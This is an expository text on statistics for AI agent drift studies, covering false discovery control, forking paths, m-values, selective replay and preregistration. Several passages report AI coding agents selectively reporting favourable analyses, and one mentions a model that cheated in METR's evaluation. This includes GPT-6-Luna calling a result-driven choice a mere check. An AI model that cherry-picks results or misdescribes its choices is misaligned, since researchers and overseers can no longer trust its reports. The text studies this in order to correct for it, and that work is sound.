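The team can't simply substitute the smaller number, because the proof of e-BH treats it as fixed. A search that stopped proposing ideas whenever an early one looked good would have a short list exactly when chance had produced a large e-value, and the lower threshold would let that e-value through. DISCO, the algorithm that Madras and colleagues propose, limits what the search can see so that it can use the number of hypotheses actually tested:

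1. A language model proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one. It sees only which range each earlier e-value falls in, such as weak, moderate or strong, and none of the target model's answers.
2. The first time a hypothesis comes up, the discovery agent fixes the statistical test and baseline for all later batches.
3. A separate model call writes a batch of new queries without seeing earlier results.
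4. The target model answers, and DISCO converts the resulting p-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running e-value.
5. DISCO stops testing a hypothesis when its e-value reaches a cap or after a set number of batches. In the main experiments these were 50 and three, and DISCO also dropped any hypothesis whose e-value fell below 0.99.
6. When the budget runs out, DISCO applies e-BH with the number of hypotheses tested.

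If e-BH runs at level α, the error bound is

FDR ≤ α × A + M × H

M is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. H is the probability that a hypothesis with a true null reaches the cap, and A is the largest expected e-value of such a hypothesis if it stays below the cap. The first term covers searches in which no true null reaches the cap, while the second counts every other search as a complete failure.

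For α = 0.05, M = 30 and k = 0.5, with a cap of 200 and three batches, A is 1.00 and H is 0.00006, so the bound is 0.052. With k = 0.2 and a cap of 50, A falls to 0.75 but H rises to 0.0026, so the bound rises to 0.12. To keep the bound at or below 5%, the researchers have to run the final step at a stricter level or choose better settings.

The experiments used a different bound, calculated after each search from that search's results. It limits the false discovery rate to 10% if no true null reached the cap, which Madras and colleagues expect to be the case about 97% of the time. Counting the other 3% as failures raises the overall limit to about 13%.

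These are the average results with equal query budgets:

| Method | True discoveries, text | Estimated FDR, text | True discoveries, images | Estimated FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.01 | 0.27 | 3.53 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.03 | 0.02 | 2.38 | 0.10 |
| Batch-by-batch search, e-BH with a fixed maximum | 4.39 | 0.01 | 4.11 | 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.11 | 0.00 | 6.92 | 0.01 |
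| Batch-by-batch search, declare any e-value of 10 or more | 7.86 | 0.01 | 5.92 | 0.01 |

The fairest comparison for DISCO is the batch-by-batch search with a fixed maximum, because both choose hypotheses adaptively. DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than that search, but the gain was uneven. In the symmetry task, DISCO found 1.05 patterns on average, compared with 1.00 for the search. Madras and colleagues count discoveries but leave their diversity to future work, so several could be variations on one pattern.

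Counting every e-value of 10 or more as a discovery did about as well, although this rule doesn't guarantee any limit on the false discovery rate. In simulations with artificial data, where real patterns were rare, its false discovery rate exceeded the target. Real effects are probably rare in a drift study too, so the rule's good results here are weak grounds for using it in one.

DISCO's estimated rate of about 0.01 is far below the allowed 0.1, which suggests it still misses patterns it could report without exceeding that limit. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes the same problem with e-BH in general.

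### Agents that remember the probes

DISCO assumes that the target model's answer to a given query does not depend on earlier queries and answers. This holds for a static model that starts each conversation afresh, but not for an agent that stores what people ask it. Thirty questions about deleting files may lead such an agent to save a note that the user worries about deletion. If the agent is then more cautious in the second batch because of that note, the search will have caused the behaviour that the study reports.

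Even if the agents forget every probe, repeated batches from the same agents are not independent evidence about memory, because a chance difference between the arms will reappear in each batch. In the extreme case, every batch gives the same p-value. After ten such batches with k = 0.5, any dimension with a p-value below about 0.06 would have an e-value above 1,200. If 60 dimensions had not drifted, the team should still expect between three and four of them to pass this threshold, which is meant to be very strict.

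Querying copies solves the first problem. The team saves each agent's state after session 30, then restores a fresh copy for every query and discards it afterwards, much as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions, so no copy has received an earlier probe. The saved state must include everything that could affect an answer, such as stored text, files and tool settings, and the underlying model must not change during the search.

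The scope of such a result depends on which agents the team saved. With one saved agent, DISCO can show that this agent, at this point in its history, behaves differently from a copy whose memory the team has wiped. That may be what the operator of a single long-running assistant wants to know.

If all 128 agents are saved, the result applies only to those agents. Even if memory had no effect, the averages of the two arms would differ slightly because the arms contain different agents. The standard error of this difference is about 0.18 standard deviations. Given enough queries, DISCO would detect the difference, which is real for the saved agents, but attributing it to memory would be a false positive.

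A claim about what memory does to agents in general therefore needs new runs in every batch. To save money, the team could test several hypotheses on separate copies of the same runs, but the e-values would then be dependent. e-BH allows this if the team fixes the maximum number of hypotheses in advance and writes each hypothesis before seeing any answers from the runs that will test it. DISCO's proof doesn't cover this case, because it requires the p-values for one hypothesis to be independent of the data on the others once their ranges are available to the search.

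For most drift studies, it is reasonable to let a language model freely search copies of the agents in the discovery set, then test its candidates on other runs. If there are 12 candidates and only one batch of test runs, Holm's method is the better choice. It requires a p-value of 0.0042 for its first discovery, while e-BH with k = 0.5 requires about 0.000004 if there is only one discovery. e-BH becomes useful when the team expects to keep adding batches.

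### Studies that keep adding hypotheses

A monitoring programme may never have a final list of hypotheses, because its staff notice a behaviour, test it, announce the result and move on to the next. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure doesn't suit this because it requires all the p-values before any decision. With online false discovery rate control, staff can decide on each hypothesis as it arrives.

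One such method is LORD, by Javanmard and Montanari, which treats the significance level as a budget. Each test spends part of the budget, and each discovery pays some back. In Sargsyan's version, the threshold for test number t is

α_t = γ_t × W + (α − W) × (the sum of γ_(t − s) over all earlier discoveries s)

Here α is the target rate, W is the initial budget, s is the number of the test that produced a discovery, and the γ values are shares that generally shrink over time and add up to 1.

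Sargsyan gives an example with α = 0.05 and W = 0.005. The first threshold is 0.00027, and the first p-value, 0.00009, passes. This discovery raises the second threshold to 0.00247, but the second p-value, 0.048, fails. The third threshold drops to 0.00057. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, Sargsyan's system had a false discovery rate of about 1%, compared with 41% when every test used a threshold of 0.05.

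A long run without discoveries makes the threshold for later tests stricter. With the same settings, if the first 19 tests find nothing, the twentieth needs a p-value of about 0.00001, compared with 0.0025 under Bonferroni over 20 tests. A team studying drift should therefore test its most plausible candidates first.

LORD's guarantee also requires that the p-value of any behaviour that has not drifted be independent of the other p-values. Testing each new idea on the same 128 agents violates this, so every hypothesis would need its own runs. Madras and colleagues describe Fischer and colleagues' online version of e-BH, which allows any dependence. The team still has to decide beforehand how to divide the error rate among hypotheses it has not yet thought of.

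## How choices made after seeing the data create false drift

The corrections described so far apply to tests that a team runs or plans to run. But a team can run a single test on one dimension and still have more than a 5% chance of a false positive if the data influenced its choice of test.

### One test that could have been another

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a hypothetical study in which Democrats and Republicans take a short mathematics test. The problems are about either health care or the military, and the researcher expects Democrats to do better with health care and Republicans with the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological; if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs one test and gets a result that fits the theory.

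The usual formula for a p-value is based on imagined repeats of the study in which there is no effect and the researcher runs the same test every time. If the researcher would instead have tested the women in the sample whenever their results looked more interesting, more of those repeats would give a significant result than the formula allows for.

Suppose context has no effect and the sample has equal numbers of men and women. A researcher looks at a plot and tests whatever stands out most from the noise, which could be the effect in men, in women or in everyone, or the difference between the sexes. Each study has only one p-value, but about 13% of them would report a false positive.

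Gelman and Loken write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices in the analysis, such as whom to exclude. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, the p-value has its ordinary meaning. In the mathematics study, the choices depend on the data, so the test is T(y; φ(y)). This differs from fishing, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best one. Gelman and Loken think few researchers fish. They regret having used the term "fishing" because people who know they ran only one test may conclude that the problem doesn't concern them.

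Stating a hypothesis in advance is not enough to prevent false drift. The psychologist Daryl Bem reported in 2011 that students could foresee where erotic images would appear on a screen, but not other images. When critics pointed to the many other patterns he could have reported, he and two colleagues replied that earlier experiments had led him to predict this one. Gelman and Loken don't dispute that, but argue that several statistical results would have fitted the same prediction. For example, if the students had done worse than chance on erotic images, Bem could have said that arousal interfered with their foresight. In a drift study, the hypothesis that memory makes agents less honest could fit a lower candour score, a higher rate of evasive answers, or a decline only late in the study.

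### Rubin's reply

In a 2017 article, Rubin agreed that forking paths are a form of multiple testing and raise the error rate. His example is a researcher who drops a question from a scale when its answers fit poorly with the rest in the current sample. Over repeated samples, the researcher would sometimes test with the question and sometimes without it.

Rubin considered four remedies. He judged preregistration ineffective, along with sensitivity analyses, which check whether a result survives other choices. He accepted the other two, a stricter significance level and a different theory of inference. For the first, the researcher would halve the significance level if there was one fork and divide it by four if there were two. For the second, the researcher could adopt a Bayesian approach or that of the statistician Ronald Fisher. Both base the inference only on the test and sample actually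 used, so tests that other data would have prompted don't count.

The stricter level is hard to apply to a drift study because the team would have to list every fork, including those that would have arisen only with different data. A change of theory doesn't remove the selection either. If researchers test men because the difference among men looks large, small p-values will be common among their tests even when context has no effect. A Bayesian analysis can deal with this through its prior. A prior that favors small effects shrinks an estimate that stands out by chance, much as the pooling method of Gelman, Hill and Yajima does, but a flat prior leaves the estimate as exaggerated as before.

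Some choices that depend on the data do no harm. Suppose the team in the running example decides whether to drop a probe by checking how consistent the answers to it were across all 128 runs, with the arm labels hidden. The team can't know which decision would favour finding drift. If it then compares the arms by shuffling whole runs, its error rate stays at 5%. The danger is greater when researchers know how a choice affects the result. Gelman and Loken discuss a study that linked men's arm circumference to their views on redistributing wealth. In the American sample, the result was not significant on the scale from the Danish study, but became significant once the researchers removed two unreliable questions. Removing them may have been sensible, but the decision depended on the data and determined whether the result was significant.

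### The forks in a drift study

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, catalogues the choices open to researchers who experiment on AI agents. They run from selecting a model and writing prompts to sampling settings, experimental design, processing of responses, analysis and reporting. Many are easy to vary and affect the results, but have no principled default. A drift study has at least eight:

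| Choice | Two defensible options | What could sway the team |
|---|---|---|
| Probe wording | A direct question, or the same issue inside a task | Pilot agents barely change on one wording |
| Judge model | The judge from earlier studies, or a newer one | One judge finds a larger gap between the arms |
| Refusals to answer | Score them as zero, or leave them out | One arm refuses more often |
| Baseline window | The first session, or the first three | The first session looks unusual |
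| Time point | Session 30, or the average of the last ten | The gap is widest at session 24 |
| Definition of drift | Average change, or share of runs that change by over a point | A few runs change a lot |
| Broken runs | Drop runs with tool failures, or keep them all | The broken runs weaken the effect |
| Model version | All data, or only data from before an update | The gap disappears after the update |

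When refusal rates differ slightly between arms, the rule for scoring refusals can decide whether a study finds drift. Suppose agents in both arms average 7 out of 10 for candour when they answer, but decline to answer 10% of the time in the memory arm and 5% in the reset arm. If the team excludes refusals, both arms score 7.0 and the study finds no drift. If it scores refusals as zero, the averages are 6.30 and 6.65. With a standard deviation of 1.0 among runs and 64 runs per arm, that gap of 0.35 is borderline significant. Both rules are reasonable, since an agent that declines to comment is not being candid but is not flattering the user either.

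Excluding runs is even riskier because it can undo the random assignment. If a full memory makes tools fail more often, dropping runs with tool failures removes agents mainly from the memory arm, and the remaining agents may differ from those in the reset arm for reasons unrelated to their values.

Suppose the team considers three judge prompts, two exclusion rules, four baseline windows and three definitions of drift. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 possible analyses for each dimension. If these were independent and memory had no effect, there would be a 97.5% chance that at least one was significant. The analyses use the same agents, so they will usually agree closely. But even if the test statistics of any two analyses had a correlation of 0.9, at least one analysis would be significant about 21% of the time. A team that always ended up with the most favourable analysis would then report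 12 or 13 false drifts among 60 dimensions, instead of 3.

Dividing the significance level by the number of analyses, as Rubin suggests, would give a threshold of about 0.0007. With correlations of 0.9, a threshold of about 0.008 would already hold the error rate at 5%, so the stricter threshold would greatly reduce statistical power without being needed to keep that rate.

Vaccaro argues that the danger depends on both how many defensible choices a design leaves open and how little it costs to try another. Experiments on people leave many choices open, but recruiting and paying participants makes repeated attempts expensive. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and standard metrics limit the choices. Experiments on AI agents combine flexible designs with reruns that cost "seconds and pennies". Researchers can therefore routinely try many versions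 without reporting them all. A paper may report one model without mentioning two others they tried, or one prompt without the dozens that preceded it.

The team could run all 72 analyses without starting a new agent, because a judge model can score the stored answers again. This would cost much less than running a new set of 128 agents for 30 sessions each.

### Published results that depend on one choice

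*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* shows how much findings of drift depend on how drift is defined. A judge model placed each simulated persona on five-point scales, for example from strongly traditional to strongly secular, with "balanced" in the middle. The strict criterion required a persona with traditional values to lean at least somewhat towards tradition, while the lenient criterion also accepted "balanced". A persona that moved from leaning traditional to balanced would therefore count as drifting only under the strict criterion.

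| Model | Drift, strict | Drift, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Gemini personas drift twice as often as GPT-4o personas under the strict criterion, but at nearly the same rate under the lenient one. The study reports both results, so readers can see that a comparison of the two models would depend on how drift is defined.

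The choice of baseline matters even more. These rates compare a persona's whole history with its first two conversations. The study also compares each persona's final values with those in its instructions. By that measure, 12.8% of GPT-4o personas moved towards values centred on security and survival, and that is only one kind of move. Most of this gap was there from the start because many personas never adopted their assigned values, so the study is right not to call it drift. But a team that chose its baseline after seeing these figures could have reported the model as either stable or unstable.

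METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a similar problem outside drift research. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete in about half of its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

Wording mattered less in a study of simulated personalities. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 personas a personality questionnaire, presented them with one of 11 life events, such as a divorce or a promotion, and repeated the questionnaire. The 11 events and five personality traits give 55 combinations. When the team reworded the events, the direction of change stayed the same in 80.0% to 92.7% of the combinations, or 44 to 51 of the 55. Random changes would agree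 in about half, so the wording does not explain most of the results. But in the other 4 to 11 combinations, two studies that each used a different wording would have reported opposite directions.

Wang and colleagues also had to decide what counted as a change, and they ignored any shift of 0.1 or less on a five-point scale. The openness score averages ten questions and the extraversion score averages eight, so a one-point change in a single answer moves openness by 0.1, which doesn't count, and extraversion by 0.125, which does. The team then left out unchanged personas when it calculated how often changes matched those found in people. If 30 of 100 personas moved in the expected direction, 10 moved the other way and 60 didn't change, the match rate would be 75%, or 30% if it included all personas. Both are legitimate measures, but a reader who sees only the 75% could easily think that most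 personas had changed as expected.

### Running every defensible analysis

A team can run all 72 analyses and publish every result, which is called a multiverse analysis. A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest and shows below each one the choices that produced it. If 70 of the 72 estimates for modesty show a decline of similar size, the choices hardly affect the result. If the declines appear only with one judge prompt, the finding may reflect that prompt more than any change in the agents.

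Vaccaro built such a curve for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number seen beforehand. She tested language models under 2,430 specifications that varied the model family, the system prompt, the distance between the anchor numbers, how the models received them, the question content and the treatment of outliers. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Depending on the specification, a researcher could report that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that their estimates move away from the anchor.

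A researcher could even pick three models from different families that all show anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check. This agreement provides little evidence of robustness if the researcher chose the models because they agreed, even though readers would normally find it reassuring.

The estimates could range this widely without most of them being wrong, because one model may show anchoring while another does not, and an effect may depend on the question. Vaccaro's simulation shows how much a researcher could gain by selecting a specification, but it does not isolate the variation that comes from analysing the same answers in different ways.

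The same distinction helps in reading a drift study's curve. Three judge prompts are meant to measure the same thing, so if they give different results, the finding is in doubt. Different definitions of drift, however, can give different results without any error. For example, memory might make five agents much less modest and not change the rest, which would raise the share of agents with a large change but barely move the average.

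A curve also needs a test, because all 72 estimates can point in the same direction by chance. If the 64 agents in the memory arm happened to be less modest, most of the analyses would show that difference. The team can shuffle whole runs between the arms, as in the Westfall-Young method, and compare the real median of the 72 estimates with the medians from the shuffled data. This gives one p-value for each dimension, so the team can apply Holm's method to 60 p-values instead of 4,320. The test covers only the choices on the team's list, and the median can miss drift that appears under only one definition.

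### AI agents as analysts

People rarely record the analyses they try and then discard. AI agents that write and run code can log every one, so researchers can see how an analyst reaches a conclusion. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) uses such agents to test whether an analyst's beliefs alone can change a result.

The experiment used four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a short statement of one belief and 20 received a statement of the opposite belief. All 40 had the same data and the same instruction to analyse them rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result. Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted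 ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

On immigration, agents with opposing beliefs tended to report effects in opposite directions. Their estimates differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap among human researchers who had analysed the same survey. When Miao and colleagues permuted the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained (p = 10⁻⁶). This gap must have come from the agents' choices, since there was no real relation to find. It is smaller than the original gap, probably because real data contain differences between countries that an analyst can adjust for in several ways, each with its own effect on the result.

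In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when they chose their final reports. Two agents found almost the same small negative association in a simple model. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs took it as evidence, while the agent with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that differences between countries explained it and added controls. Both reactions are reasonable, but each agent might have reacted differently to a positive association. Gelman and Loken described this process, and the agents' logs record the steps.

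Reviewers who saw only the final analyses could not have detected it, because even a perfect reviewer can judge only whether an analysis is sound, not whether the analyst would have chosen it if the results had been different. Another AI model checked all 160 reports for major errors and passed 137 (86%), with no significant difference in pass rate between opposing beliefs. Three human experts reviewed a sample of 40 reports, and a majority of them passed 31 (78%). The experts often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.30 where 1 is perfect, so passing review was not a precise standard.

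### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, to show how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run on the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

Here t is the reported result, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those without major errors. An m-value compares the reported result with what other analyses of the same data could give, rather than with what the same analysis could give on other data, as a p-value does. If the shift reported for modesty were the largest of the 72 estimates, and all 72 analyses were equally likely, its m-value would be 2 × 1/72, or about 0.028.

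Nobody has a complete list of the possible analyses, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes descriptions of analysts with opposing beliefs and of one with no stated belief.
2. Several agents with each description analyse the data and log every analysis they try.
3. Other agents criticise the analyses, have them revised, and discard those with major errors.
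4. The m-value is twice the share of the remaining analyses that are at least as extreme as the reported result, in the same direction.

For the immigration question, this left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. The middle 95% had z-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. One human team had reported a z-statistic of −12.2, which is overwhelming evidence by the usual standard, but its m-value was 0.03.

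If the human researchers had picked their analyses at random from this set, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues interpret the excess as a sign of selective reporting. Differences in method could also explain part of it, since about 20% of the human analyses used methods that none of the agents had tried, and these may give more extreme results without any selection.

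A result with a low m-value may still be right, because the unusual analysis may be the only one that handles a problem correctly. And if the two arms of a drift study differ by chance, a typical analysis can produce a false positive with a high m-value.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) argues that the m-value depends on which agents are in the comparison set. Adding an analyst with extreme anti-immigration views makes strongly negative results more common in the set, so a result that used to look unusual may no longer do so, even though neither the data nor the analysis has changed. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They found that agents from another company gave very similar m-values, but those agents used the same kind of contrasting beliefs.

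Gunsilius and colleagues also repeated the immigration experiment with a corrected version of the data. The results with Sonnet 4.6 were much the same. 13 of 18 agents with anti-immigration beliefs reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 agents with pro-immigration beliefs reported a significant positive effect. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its assigned belief.

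Assigned beliefs no longer steered the newer models, but a request for an interesting finding still led them to select results. In another experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.05 or less in 98% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. A drift researcher who asks an agent to find the most striking change in the data is making a similar request.

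### Selective replay

Researchers can reset an AI agent and run it again, which they can't do with a human analyst. Gunsilius and colleagues use this in a method called selective replay, which estimates how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result and corrects the p-value accordingly.

Suppose an agent chooses an analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is the analysis's p-value, so a smaller p-value makes the choice more likely. If there is no effect, the p-value is below 0.05 in 5% of all datasets, but in 9.75% of the datasets for which the agent chooses the analysis. A reported p-value of 0.05 should therefore be corrected to 0.0975.

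Real agents don't follow a known formula, so the method has to estimate this relation:

1. The agent analyses the full data, reports a p-value and leaves the code for its analysis.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the saved code on each.
3. They sort the subsamples into a favourable group, in which the code gives a p-value no larger than the reported one, and an unfavourable group.
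4. They start the agent afresh on subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.

If a is the share of replays that choose the analysis in the favourable group, and b the share in the unfavourable group, then

corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

When a and b are equal, the agent's choice didn't depend on the result and p stays the same. When a is larger than b, p goes up.

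In one application, GPT-6-Luna received the immigration data and a request from a fictional pro-immigration think tank for the most compelling finding. It tried six measures of support for the welfare state, found a negative association with immigration for each, and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate", which had a p-value of 0.0123. In the replays, the agent chose the same analysis for 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. These rates (a = 0.158 and b = 0.064) give a corrected p-value of about 0.030. The agent had described its comparison of outcomes as a check, not a decision based on results, but it was about two and a half times as likely to choose this analysis when the result was favourable.

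In the simulated employment programme, GPT-6-Luna's uncorrected results were significant in 98% of datasets. With 640 replays per dataset, the corrected test rejected a true null hypothesis in 5 of 99 datasets (5.1%), so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. On data from three published studies with a fake or randomly reassigned treatment, the correction reduced the rejection rate from 97.1% to 5.9%.

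The correction reduces power. When the programme actually raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect in 78.8% of datasets, while selective replay after an open search detected it in 49.5%. A team that already knows which dimension matters would do better to name it beforehand.

Agents sometimes correct for multiple testing on their own, but they count the wrong tests. In an analysis of minimum wages and employment, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and used Holm's method to raise its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In replays on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and over a quarter of the replays chose an analysis outside the original 26. A valid correction would have to count every analysis the agent would have reported if the data had been different. Gunsilius and colleagues found 129 such analyses, and correcting for all of them would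 have raised the p-value to 1. Selective replay gave a p-value of 0.053 because it corrects only for how much the choice of this analysis depended on its result.

The method assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and chooses the same analysis often enough for the researchers to estimate both shares. In the simulated programme, 19 of 99 analyses never reappeared in either group, so no estimate was possible for them. The method also assumes that the agent's choices depend on the results in much the same way in a small sample as in the full data.

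That last condition is a problem for the running example. The subsamples have to consist of whole agent runs, for the same reason that the team can't count separate answers. Gunsilius and colleagues mostly used subsamples of 10%, which here would mean 13 runs, or about six per arm. The coding agent could hardly see the same patterns in 13 runs as in 128. In the immigration application they used 16 of 46 countries, and a similar share would give the team about 45 runs. Even then, selective replay would correct only for the coding agent's choices. If the researchers reworded a probe or changed the agent's instructions after seeing results, replay could not recreate that decision.

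## Preregistration of experiments on AI agents

Selective replay cannot correct for choices researchers made while the results were coming in. Preregistration avoids this problem by having them settle their hypotheses, methods and analyses before they collect any data, so the data cannot influence the choice of analysis. They also deposit a time-stamped record of these decisions that others can check.

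### What researchers freeze and where they deposit it

The plan has to be specific enough that the team has no choices left to make about the analysis once it sees the data. "Memory makes agents less honest" is too vague, since several results would fit it. In the running example, the team might plan to compare the change in candour from session 1 to session 30 between the 64 memory runs and the 64 reset runs. It would count a refusal as zero, keep runs in which a tool failed, and use a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level. The plan would also include what the team will conclude if the result is not significant.

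Most researchers file the plan with a public registry, which records the date. ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry of medical trials, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries. OSF Registries, run by the non-profit Center for Open Science, has more than 100,000 public registrations from many fields, and AsPredicted offers a shorter form.

Researchers who work with code sometimes also use a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string, and changing one character of the file produces a different string. If a team publishes the string before the study and the plan afterwards, anyone can confirm that the plan has not changed. The OpenTimestamps service anchors the string in the Bitcoin blockchain, so the team can't backdate it. But a hash doesn't prove that there was only one plan. A team could hash ten plans with different predictions and publish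 only the plan whose prediction came true.

Studies rarely go exactly to plan. If the provider withdraws the judge model after session 20, the team has to choose another. Readers then need to know what the team planned, what it did instead, why, and whether anyone had seen a comparison of the arms before the change. If someone had, the team should treat the new analysis as exploratory, or at least report how the result changes with other judges.

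Ordinary preregistration doesn't require anyone to review the plan before the study starts or to publish the result. Registered Reports, a format that the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, add both requirements. Researchers submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan before they collect data, so reviewers can still demand changes. The journal then commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. A finding that memory changes nothing would be as publishable as a finding of drift. The drawback for agent research is that a round of review before the experiment adds to the publication delay, and Imas complained that models are out of date by the time a journal publishes.

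### Evidence from research on people

Psychologists took up preregistration after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro describes the best-known test of replication, in which the Open Science Collaboration found in 2015 that 97% of the original studies had reported significant results but only 36% of the replications did, with effects about half as large. Choosing analyses after seeing the data could produce this pattern, and so could publishing only significant results from small studies.

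In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined whether registration changes what researchers report, using 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Registration was strongly associated with the shift towards null results, while the use of placebo comparisons had not changed and industry sponsorship made no difference.

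A researcher who must name the primary outcome in advance can't switch to a more favourable one afterwards, which would explain the fall in favourable results. But other things changed at about the same time as registration became normal. If ordinary heart treatment had improved by 2000, for example, a new drug would have added less benefit. Comparing the two periods can't separate these causes.

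In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found that 96% of a random sample of 152 standard psychology papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. The 96% is hard to explain without selection, because even if every hypothesis in those papers were true, the studies would need an average power of about 96% to succeed that often. The 44% is easier to explain, since studies with 90% power would produce it if about 46% of the hypotheses were true.

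The gap of 52 percentage points still doesn't measure the effect of the format. Many of the Registered Reports were replications, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, because it guarantees that a null result will be published. The format also combines a fixed plan with a promise to publish, so we can't tell from the comparison how much a plan alone would achieve.

In 2024, Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is significant. One such sign is a surplus of results just beyond the significance threshold. Preregistered trials showed about as much p-hacking as the others, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. This fits the forking-paths argument, since a registration that names only a topic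 and a sample size leaves most analysis choices open.

Vaccaro concludes from early evidence that the reforms are working, but a 2024 study by Olmo van den Akker and colleagues is less favourable. It matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that had no preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power analysis, but they did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects.

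One possible reason is that researchers don't keep to their plans. Aline Claesen and colleagues compared 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* with their preregistered plans. Only two followed their plan fully, and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one undisclosed deviation, and nine of those disclosed none of their deviations. The deviations mainly concerned sample size, exclusions and the statistical analysis. Some were probably harmless, but readers who relied on the badge could not have known about the undisclosed ones.

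These comparisons are observational. Researchers who register may be more careful, work on different questions or face stricter journals, and any of these could change their results. A stronger argument for preregistration is that if the analysis is fixed in advance and the test is valid, the false positive rate is 5%, whatever the researchers hoped to find. The studies of published papers are more useful for showing how often that guarantee doesn't apply because plans are too vague or researchers don't follow them closely enough.

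### A template for experiments on agents

A standard form written for human participants has no field for a model's version or its memory settings. Vaccaro therefore proposes a template for experiments with AI agents. It starts with the system under test:

- *Model.* The exact identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4". For a model reached through a provider's interface, the plan adds the interface version and date of access, and for a downloadable model, the hash of its parameters.
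- *Settings.* The temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, along with random seeds, limits on length and time, and the number of retries.
- *Prompts.* The full text of every instruction and example, because small changes in wording or layout can alter behaviour.
- *Retrieval.* How the system finds stored material, what it can draw on, and how it filters and ranks the results.

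Retrieval matters most for value drift. Two agents with the same stored notes can behave differently if one sees its latest three notes and the other sees the three most relevant to the task. Vaccaro also lists memory settings among the choices that researchers can adjust until the results look right. One such choice is whether to clear an agent's state between trials or leave it in place, which in a drift study defines the two arms.

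If a language model judges the answers, the plan includes the model's version, its exact prompt and a rule for cases where judges disagree or decline to score. It also includes a rule for agents that refuse to answer. Researchers can exclude a refusal, fill in a value, treat it as its own category or ask again. Asking again can erase a difference in how often agents refuse, which may be the drift the team is looking for. For example, if agents refuse 10% of the time in the memory arm and 5% in the reset arm, and attempts are independent, three retries reduce the refusal rate to about 0.01% in the memory arm and even less in the reset arm.

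The template requires a primary outcome, a test and a decision rule for each confirmatory analysis. Researchers who want to show that a result is robust must list every model and prompt variant beforehand and report them all. If memory has no effect and the tests are independent, a team that tests only three models has a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting three significant results. The chance of finding at least three to report rises to about 1 in 450 if the team tests six models without disclosing them all.

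Some designs need a pilot before the team can settle the details. In these cases the team can use a staged plan, which fixes the rules for each later stage in advance. In Vaccaro's example, researchers add 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%. A drift study could do the same with its probes. If nearly every agent gets the top mark for candour in the first session, the probe can't detect improvement, so the team replaces it with a harder one already written.

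Researchers have to disclose how many prompts they tried during piloting, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before registering one. She says this is often legitimate, but warns that choosing the prompt that gave the expected pattern raises the risk of a false positive.

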